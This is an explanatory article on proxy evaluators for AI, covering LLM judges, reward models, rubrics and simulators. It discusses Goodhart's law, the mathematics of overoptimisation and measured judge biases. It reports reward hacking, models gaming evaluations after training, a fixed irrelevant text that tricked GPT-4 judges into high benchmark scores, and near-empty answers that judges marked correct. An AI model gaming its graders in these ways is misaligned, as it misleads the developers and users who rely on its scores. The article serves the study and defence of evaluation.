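# Proxy Evaluators in AI: How Rubrics, Graders and Simulations Are Gamed and Checked

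## What a proxy evaluator is and how its scores are used

A proxy evaluator is anything that scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system in place of a direct measurement of what people want from it. It may be a checklist, a second AI model, a suite of automatic tests or a simulated environment. Developers use proxy evaluators when the real outcome, such as whether medical advice is sound or whether a robot works in a kitchen, is too slow, expensive or hard to measure directly. They use the scores to compare systems, pick the best of several outputs and train new models. A score can rise without a matching improvement in the outcome, so a reported gain may overstate the real one.

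The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has been studying an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about preparing for a procedure and recovering from it. To establish that an answer is right, a physician has to check it against the patient's procedure and the approved guidance. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had two physicians independently classify 1,285 exchanges between the assistant and 112 patients. The physicians resolved disagreements through discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The researchers then gave a language model the same exchanges, along with written decision rules and clinical guidance, and compared its verdicts with the physicians'.

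The physicians judged 928 responses correct and 357 incorrect, which puts the assistant's accuracy at 72.2%. The model judged 913 correct, or 71.1%. They agreed less closely on individual responses, where the model rejected 50 that the physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that they had rejected. These errors largely offset each other in the total. The model therefore works well for estimating the assistant's average accuracy, but someone who uses it to catch wrong answers will miss about one in ten.

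The target is the quality people care about, in this case an answer's accuracy, relevance and safety for the patient. The proxy evaluator, or proxy, is everything that produces scores in the physicians' place, including the decision rules and the guidance. Its grader is the part that turns an answer into a verdict. Here the grader is the language model, but it can also be a program or a person. Researchers call the system under evaluation the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The physicians' agreed verdicts are the reference measure, a more trusted score for checking the proxy.

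A reference measure can itself be inaccurate. Physicians disagree, so the Mayo team needed a procedure for settling disagreements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three leading language models from different families as their reference, and they describe the panel as stronger than the grader under test but "not ground truth". It also matters whether the policy and its grader are likely to make the same mistakes. The Mayo assistant and its judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model may have contributed to their results, and that overlap in the clinical texts available to the two systems could produce correlated errors.

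### Why people use proxies

Expert evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) put the cost of human evaluation at $9.17 per response, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of their five model judges. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary of patient records, while their best model judge took 22 seconds. Writing the criteria for a good output also takes time. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted sets of criteria, at about $29.50 a set. A language model wrote its own sets for 2 cents each.

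Training raises the cost of grading because it requires so many grades. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on 12,519 medical prompts and went through them five times. If physicians had graded one answer per prompt on each pass, at $9.17 an answer, the grading would have cost about $574,000, compared with about $7,500 for a proxy grader at 12 cents an answer. The actual difference would be larger, because the training method compares several answers to the same prompt. Research on how proxies fail is expensive for the same reason. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed so many human judgments to measure those failures precisely that they used a large model in place of humans.

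Proxies are also repeatable. Williams and colleagues ran each model judge three times over the same answers, and its ratings agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Pairs of clinicians averaged 0.32. Part of that gap arises because each model was compared with itself, while each clinician was compared with a colleague; pairs of different models averaged 0.53. Consistency still helps developers, who can rerun the evaluation after each change to the system and attribute most of the difference in scores to that change.

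Many tasks have no direct check. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. But an open-ended medical answer has to be factually correct, complete, relevant and safe, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that no simple check covers all four.

### Kinds of proxy

Several kinds of proxy score text directly. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives any new answer a single number, its prediction of how much people would like it. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers with a verdict or a score. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "tells the patient which symptoms require a call to the clinic"; a grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share of the available weight that the answer earns.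 A test suite is a set of programs that run code the system has written and compare the results with the expected results.

Other proxies replace the environment a system will work in. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer or patient in a conversation with the system under test. A physical simulator uses programmed laws of motion to calculate what a robot's movements would do. A world model learns from recorded experience to predict what follows an action, so it can replace a programmed simulator.

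These kinds of evaluator can be combined. A rubric needs a grader to apply it, and a conversation with a simulated user needs something to judge whether it went well. When an evaluation has two parts, either can make it fail even if the other is sound. For example, the rubric may leave out something important, or the grader may misread it.

### Three uses of a score

Optimisation pressure is how hard people or algorithms push outputs or policies towards a high proxy score. It depends mostly on how they use the score.

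The least consequential use of a score is to report it. In the Mayo study, the judge evaluated past exchanges, and its verdicts did not affect the assistant's answers or patient care. The judge's mistakes could make the assistant's reported accuracy wrong, but nothing in the process made those mistakes more common.

Selecting by proxy score puts more pressure on the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues used values of n as high as 60,000. Developers also use proxy scores to choose among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Each additional candidate raises the chance of finding a better one, but also of finding one that the proxy overrates.

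Training on the score usually applies the most optimization pressure. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, samples new outputs from the adjusted policy, scores them and adjusts again. Best-of-n can only find answers that the original policy already produces occasionally, but training changes what the policy produces. Because each adjustment builds on the last, the outputs can drift far from those on which people checked the proxy. However, when Gao and colleagues plotted proxy scores against their more trusted scores, selection and training gave similar curves, which suggests that very heavy selection can do as much damage as a short training run.

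Repeated development can also put selection pressure on a score that people only report. A team that revises its system after every evaluation and keeps the revisions that raise the score is running a selection process by hand. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors vote between the answers of competing models. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score found by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted their own variants to the live site and found that multiple submissions can give an advantage even when the underlying models are identical, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true value. The graders were human voters, so automatic grading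 was not the cause.

Collaco and colleagues guarded against the same effect when they built their judge. They refined its instructions on 132 questions that physicians had invented, then froze the instructions before running the judge on real patients' exchanges. Their agreement figures therefore come from material they had not used to tune the judge. That precaution would not cover a later version of the assistant that engineers had tuned to raise its scores from the judge.

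### Error, bias and gaming

A proxy's score can differ from the target because of random error or systematic bias, and more data reduces only the random error. Random error makes a grader score some answers too high and others too low, so the mistakes average out over many answers. Systematic bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. The judges that Williams and colleagues tested had little random error from run to run, yet GPT-5's odds of giving a higher rating were a third of the human evaluators' odds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were nearly six times as high as the human evaluators'. Running either model again would have reproduced its bias. Uniform leniency may do little harm when comparing two systems, since it raises both scores, but a bias towards a feature that one system shows more than the other, such as length, distorts the comparison.

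Gaming means raising the proxy score without a matching gain in the target. It changes the outputs, whereas error and bias are properties of the proxy. The 35 wrong answers that passed the Mayo judge are grader errors. It would be gaming if a training run, a selection step or a team of engineers made such answers more frequent because they pass. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs can therefore understate the rate after optimisation, when the outputs have shifted towards the proxy's weak points.

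A proxy evaluator can be gamed without any intent to game it. Best-of-n sampling is the clearest example, because the policy never receives the score and does not change, yet sorting its answers by score brings the overrated ones to the top. Intent is also unnecessary when the policy does learn. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from researchers whose systems surprised them, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could earn that reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Gaming that a policy learns in training or carries out to obtain a score is called reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) contrasts it with scheming, in which a model pursues objectives at odds with its designers' intent. Reward hacking requires only a flawed reward and enough optimisation, so it can appear in models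 that otherwise behave well.

A model that learns to game its evaluator during training can also keep doing so afterward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the exploits that models learn during training from those that finished models carry out in use, and measures the second kind in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. A model may therefore game an evaluation even when it is not being trained.

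### Goodhart's law

Economists described the underlying problem long before language models existed. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes as its starting point, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the "target" is the proxy people aim at, not the quality they care about. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related and arguably came first. It adds that relying heavily on an indicator tends to corrupt the process it monitors.

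Neither wording explains how the relationship breaks down. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together. They note that these mechanisms do not exactly match what Goodhart discussed.

Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect proxy measures the target plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, when the tallest candidates are rarely the best players. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings no longer track the damage the wind does. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes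 its connection with the goal, as when a developer sites windmills by measured wind speed but builds so many close together that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it.

The mechanisms call for different responses. If regressional error is the only problem and the noise is well behaved, Gao and colleagues show that the target still rises with the proxy, but by less than the score suggests. The highest scorer is still the best choice, and the only correction needed is to discount its score. If errors are occasionally enormous, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that higher proxy scores can go with lower target values among the top scorers. Extremal failures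 are harder to foresee because the proxy may work well until optimization pressure becomes high.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, while causal failures require someone to intervene. If the Mayo team kept only the best-scoring of several answers to each patient, it would risk picking answers that the judge happened to overrate. The team would make a causal error if it had the assistant quote more of the clinic's guidance because correct answers tend to quote it, but the quotations did nothing to make the advice correct. An outside supplier that wanted the contract and knew the judge's decision rules could write answers to satisfy those rules.

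## How optimisation raises a proxy's score faster than the target

Selection on random error is the simplest mechanism behind Goodhart's law, and a short calculation shows how much it inflates a gain. If the calculation also includes one rare flaw, the target falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the proxy score equals an output's target value plus an error. The target value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Randomly chosen outputs average 0 on both the target and the proxy. A developer then applies best-of-n sampling with n = 100.

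If a proxy score is the sum of the target value and an independent error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 proxy scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because target and error have equal variance, each contributes half of that winning score on average, or about 1.77.

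The same reasoning covers unequal variances. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Because the error is independent of the target, the covariance of target and proxy is just var(target), and the variance of the proxy is var(target) + var(error). The real share of a gain in proxy score is therefore

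var(target) / (var(target) + var(error)).

If the error's standard deviation is half the target's, 80% of the gain in proxy score is a gain in the target, and this share falls to 20% if the error's standard deviation is twice the target's. The share does not depend on n, so drawing more outputs raises the target and the overstatement in the same proportion. Gao and colleagues derive this discount for regressional Goodhart, and it also holds approximately for small, bounded errors with other distributions.

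With a perfect proxy, best-of-100 would yield a target value of 2.51. Selecting with the noisy proxy achieves 71% of that improvement, even though the proxy score is twice the actual target value. Scoring the selected candidate again with an independent error would give the correct value of 1.77 on average, while a grader that makes the same error every time would give 3.55 again.

### A rare flaw

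Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it the top proxy score but a target value of −2. A flawed output wins whenever at least one appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The expected target value is therefore 0.999ⁿ times the ordinary winner's value, minus 2 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Outputs drawn (n) | Target value without the flaw | Chance of drawing a flawed output | Target value with the flaw |
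|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −0.42 |

The expected target value peaks at about 1.43, near n = 70, and returns to zero at around n = 750. Before the peak, the developer has an inflated gain, meaning that the proxy overstates the improvement but more selection still helps. After the peak, more selection raises the proxy score and lowers the target value, which is overoptimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. To correct for an inflated gain, the developer only needs to discount the measured improvement, but correcting overoptimisation requires less selection or a better proxy. Even past the peak, best-of-100 still gives far better outputs than a random draw.

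The flaw lowers the average target value of unselected outputs by only 0.002, so a check on ordinary outputs can easily miss it. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain why selection exposes it. The effect of best-of-n on the target depends only on how the target varies with an output's rank by proxy score, and as n grows, nearly all the weight falls on the highest ranks. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A defect in the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect while n is far below 1/δ. In the example, the target value starts to fall well before n = 1,000 because a flawed winner lowers it by about 3.7 points, while each additional draw adds very little.

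Their analysis also shows that best-of-n can get worse with more draws only if, in some region of high scores, outputs with higher scores have lower target value on average. Without such a region, more draws cannot make the result worse on average, however noisy the scores are.

### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used it to score pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers for proxy score, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the answers' scores from the gold model along the way, keeping that model fixed throughout.

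They plotted the scores against KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the original one, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For best-of-n they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every individual output is very unlikely, as with long answers that the model almost never repeats word for word.

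Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the normal example, the square root arises because shifting the mean of a standard normal distribution by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the divergence. With independent normal error and no flaw, the target would rise roughly in proportion to d and never fall, as the αd term alone describes. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend in the curve, which the β term captures, mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the outputs move away from those on which the proxy learned. They attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to selection on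 noise.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. This formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot describe the very start of training.

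The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They could not find a similarly good formula for the proxy scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given stage of optimisation or overoptimisation, so the same divergence represents different amounts of optimisation pressure under the two methods.

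With the policy and the quantity of data fixed, the gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger, and β fell smoothly as the proxy's number of parameters rose. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

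A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance under ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls as n increases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions, and reports that larger n increasingly favoured candidate actions whose predicted scores were too high.

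### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer trains a proxy on M comparisons and allows the policy to move at most K nats from its starting point, the attainable gain in target value grows roughly as

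√min(log M, K).

How much a policy can improve is limited by the amount of data or by the policy's room to change, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation cannot make up for missing data, nor can more data help a policy that has too little room to change.

The proof sets a separate upper bound on each quantity. It treats the target values of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and assumes the starting policy chooses among them without information about these values. The first bound follows from the number of nats needed to shift a normal mean, as in the square-root argument above, so K nats can raise the average target value by at most σ√(2K).

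A policy is also subject to a second ceiling, set by the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer has no information about the value of any others, so choosing a response outside that set yields an average result. Suppose also that only a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt. Then at most about 2pM of the compared responses are available for that prompt, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

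Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to the limit by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, and picking the highest-ranked suitable response that the divergence budget allows. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, using fewer responses changes the attainable gain only by a constant factor when the budgets are large. A similar result holds when the comparisons are noisy.

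Their experiment followed the 2022 design with larger models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 responses and selected among them by proxy score. They tried many values of n and recorded each proxy's highest average gain in gold score.

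When the labels were free of noise, a line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak gains. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% for that proxy and the researchers could not distinguish the two statistically. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M over all the alternatives. With noisy labels, √log M explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the range given in the paper's abstract.

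Except for the rejected forms in M and √M, all these forms imply that the benefit of data grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the divergence budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n with large n, the divergence is about log n − 1, so following this advice means increasing the number of draws, n, roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. Developers cannot get a starting value for n from this advice, because p is a simplification that they cannot readily measure. With 300,000 comparisons, setting the budget K equal to log(pM) would suggest about 800 draws if p were one in 1,000, and about 8,000 if it were one in 100.

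The theorem shows that excess optimisation cannot raise the limit, but not that the target must fall. The proxy in its construction predicts target values as well as the data permit, and optimising it further merely stops helping. The warning about harm is based on experiments with real proxies, which make worse errors. The reported fits test the height of the peak, but not whether it occurs at the recommended budget. Besides using best-of-n, the researchers reweighted a pool of existing responses to approximate what reinforcement learning would produce, rather than training a policy.

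### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting KL divergence keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the proxy was reliable, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail to prevent overoptimisation if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, so enormous errors, though rare, are much more likely than under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

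A policy can exploit such errors by behaving normally almost all the time and occasionally producing an output with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If one in every 1,000 of a policy's outputs has an error above 1,000, the average error, and hence the average proxy score, rises by about 1.5, but this requires only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with the same variance by 1.5 would require at least 0.375 nats, nearly 30 times as much.

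Rarer and larger errors can raise the average with even less KL divergence. If the policy produces errors above one million once in a million outputs, the average rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an event has become, multiplied by its new frequency, and with a heavy tail the falling frequency outweighs the growing logarithm. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. Almost all outputs stay the same, so if the target has no heavy tail, its average ends no higher than it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

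The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using their best find in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was not an efficient exploit. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

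Bounding a score limits the size of its errors but does not prevent overoptimisation. The flawed output in the earlier example could have a maximum score of 10 and still win every time it appeared. A KL limit does restrict how often a policy can produce that output, because a policy that always produced it would be log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from its starting point.

Light tails also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty allows the target to rise indefinitely if the target has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They suggest that the independence assumption fails in practice, because the features that raise the proxy's error may also make an output worse. They also leave open the possibility that the 2022 reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

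Even without such a direct link to quality, errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad outputs. The highest scores then come mostly from bad outputs with large positive errors. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can then do worse than random selection, even when each output's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero. In one simulation where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so good ranking on average doesn't show that the top-ranked outputs are good.

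### When the gold model is wrong

The 2022 and 2026 scaling experiments are both limited by using a model as the gold standard. Optimisation may exploit errors that this gold model shares with the proxy. Both scores would then rise while the real target stayed flat or fell, and the measured curves would understate the problem. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

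One of the paper's examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", the usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a confused description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. This is how a proxy is expected to fail. But at n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold score therefore recovered on this question, but a person who knows the riddle would probably not accept that recovery as real.

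Overoptimisation also appears in experiments that use human judgments instead of synthetic labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which people compared human-written summaries with summaries from models optimised to different degrees against a reward model. Light optimisation improved the models' summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Human judgments are an imperfect reference too. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a set of comparisons, and people can prefer an output that merely appears to do what they want.

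When a task has checkable answers, researchers can measure correctness without a gold model or human preferences. Gui and colleagues used existing data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, with 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 learned reward models on each of the five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming, the top eighth of answers by proxy score was less often correct than the average answer. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by the time it was choosing among 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The remaining combinations showed no such failure near the top, but 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal a flaw that appears once in 1,000.

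## Language-model judges and the surface features that sway them

Unlike a reward model, which returns only a number, a language-model judge follows written instructions and can explain its verdict. A developer can adapt it to a new task by rewriting the prompt instead of collecting thousands of human comparisons. But that prompt also contains the answer being judged, and details of the answer's wording or placement can change the verdict without changing the answer's quality.

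### One verdict, step by step

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, give a complete example. A user asks how far the AI is from Paris. One assistant explains that an AI has no physical location (answer A), and another says only that it is not sure (answer B). The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives one prompt containing the instructions, the question and both answers. The instructions tell it to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. It must explain its choice briefly and end with the letter of the better answer in double square brackets. As a test, the researchers also inserted an invented claim that 90% of people prefer B.

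The judge's reply said that A cleared up a false premise, dismissed the claim about popularity and ended with the letter A. A program then recorded the last bracketed letter as the verdict and ignored the rest of the reply.

Some replies contain no verdict, because the judge refuses or ignores the format. Lukassen and colleagues excluded these replies, which made up at most 2% of any judge's total. A program that fills in a default score instead can hide a failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 out of 5 for each one without warning. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so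 the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the optimiser kept the broken prompt.

The order in which a judge gives its score and its reasons also matters. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a score that comes first cannot be based on reasons written after it. When Wahi made a judge of code quality write its reasons before its score, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the same rubric. Four earlier rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no improvement. The gain was five of 54 code repositories, or three compared with the original prompt. For 39 of the 54, the reference score came from another model that engineers had calibrated against human scores.

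For questions with a known answer, developers often add that answer to the judge's prompt. The judge then only has to decide whether the system's answer matches it. This is useful when correct answers vary too much in form for a simple program to compare.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to supply its own standard. In one of Wahi's cases, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1 because it would run out of memory under sustained load. Comparing two answers removes the need for a fixed scale, but the winner may still be a bad answer, and a system's win rate depends on its opponent.

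Comparing answers side by side also makes their order matter. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a small generative judge reversed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the answers swapped places, compared with 0.2% for a reward model that scored each answer separately.

### How large the biases are

Lukassen and colleagues measured each bias by taking pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changing something that should not affect the choice, and calculating the share of verdicts that changed. They subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. They tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text.

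Position used to be the best-known bias in language-model judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, the two older judges. For the five judges from 2026, the excess was at most 6 per 100. All eight typed decision models still had a position bias, of up to 24 in 100, despite instructions to ignore the order.

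Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found more variation among 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational tasks. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first position was from 50%. This deviation ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, deviated by 8.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were strongly biased and almost perfectly repeatable. The measure can miss instability, because a judge that switches towards the first position as often as towards the second scores zero.

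Judges no longer all respond to length in the same way. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), judges from the Gemini and Llama families preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. A Claude judge leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, strongly enough to prefer the worse answer when the better one was padded. Norman and colleagues report correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. However, these correlations pool all pairs, so a judge that rewards length in some pairs and penalises it in others would also have a correlation near zero.

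Evidence on formatting is thinner. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) examined the errors Gemini 1.5 Pro made when comparing answers to questions about images. A preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, could explain 20.0% of those errors, and a preference for the longer answer could explain 73.3%. These shares are upper limits, because a judge can choose the longer or better-formatted answer for other reasons.

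Tone strongly affects judges' decisions, and newer judges are no less susceptible than older ones. When Lukassen and colleagues presented the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges showed the bias too. Part of the drop may be justified, because another model had rewritten the answers. The better answer in each pair was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and rewriting it in an emotional tone can weaken both qualities. The researchers had no human judgments of the rewritten answers, so they could not separate this effect from bias.

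The effect of confidence on a judge seems to depend on how an answer expresses it. An invented citation can make an answer look authoritative, but it now tends to count against the answer. For the typical typed decision model, a citation on the better answer cut accuracy from 66% to 41%, while one on the worse answer raised it to 81%. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible. Open boasting gained little when Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They gave a GPT-4 judge texts containing only claims of their own excellence, and these won less than 1% of comparisons.

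Judges may also favour their own outputs. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that they tended to score their own answers higher. Higher scores are weak evidence of bias on their own, since some of those answers may have been better. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 43.3% of the judge's errors were consistent with a preference for its own answers. A judge with no such preference would also make some errors in its own favour, so that figure does not establish a bias either.

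A bias can affect training even if it never reverses a verdict, because a training run may use the judge's probability as the reward. For four of the features that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including position and tone, the typical typed decision model gave the same verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts.

### Answers with no content

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues showed that a system can score highly on benchmarks without answering the questions. Their "null model" returns the same irrelevant text whatever it is asked. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on this benchmark, compared with 57.5% for the best verified system at the time. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench and won 83.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto.

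The text interfered with how the judge read the evaluation prompt, which mixes trusted instructions with text from the system under test. It did not resemble a good answer. The researchers tuned it without seeing the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the attack. Because the text was short, the benchmark's correction for length raised its win rate above the raw 76.9%.

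All three benchmarks used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. Developers have since replaced it with stronger models, but the experiment does not show whether a similar text would sway those. Zheng and colleagues called for benchmarks to adopt defences against cheating.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language-model judge with access to reference answers graded a model's outputs. The outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained no solution, but the judge kept marking them correct. The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges and found false positive rates as high as 80%.

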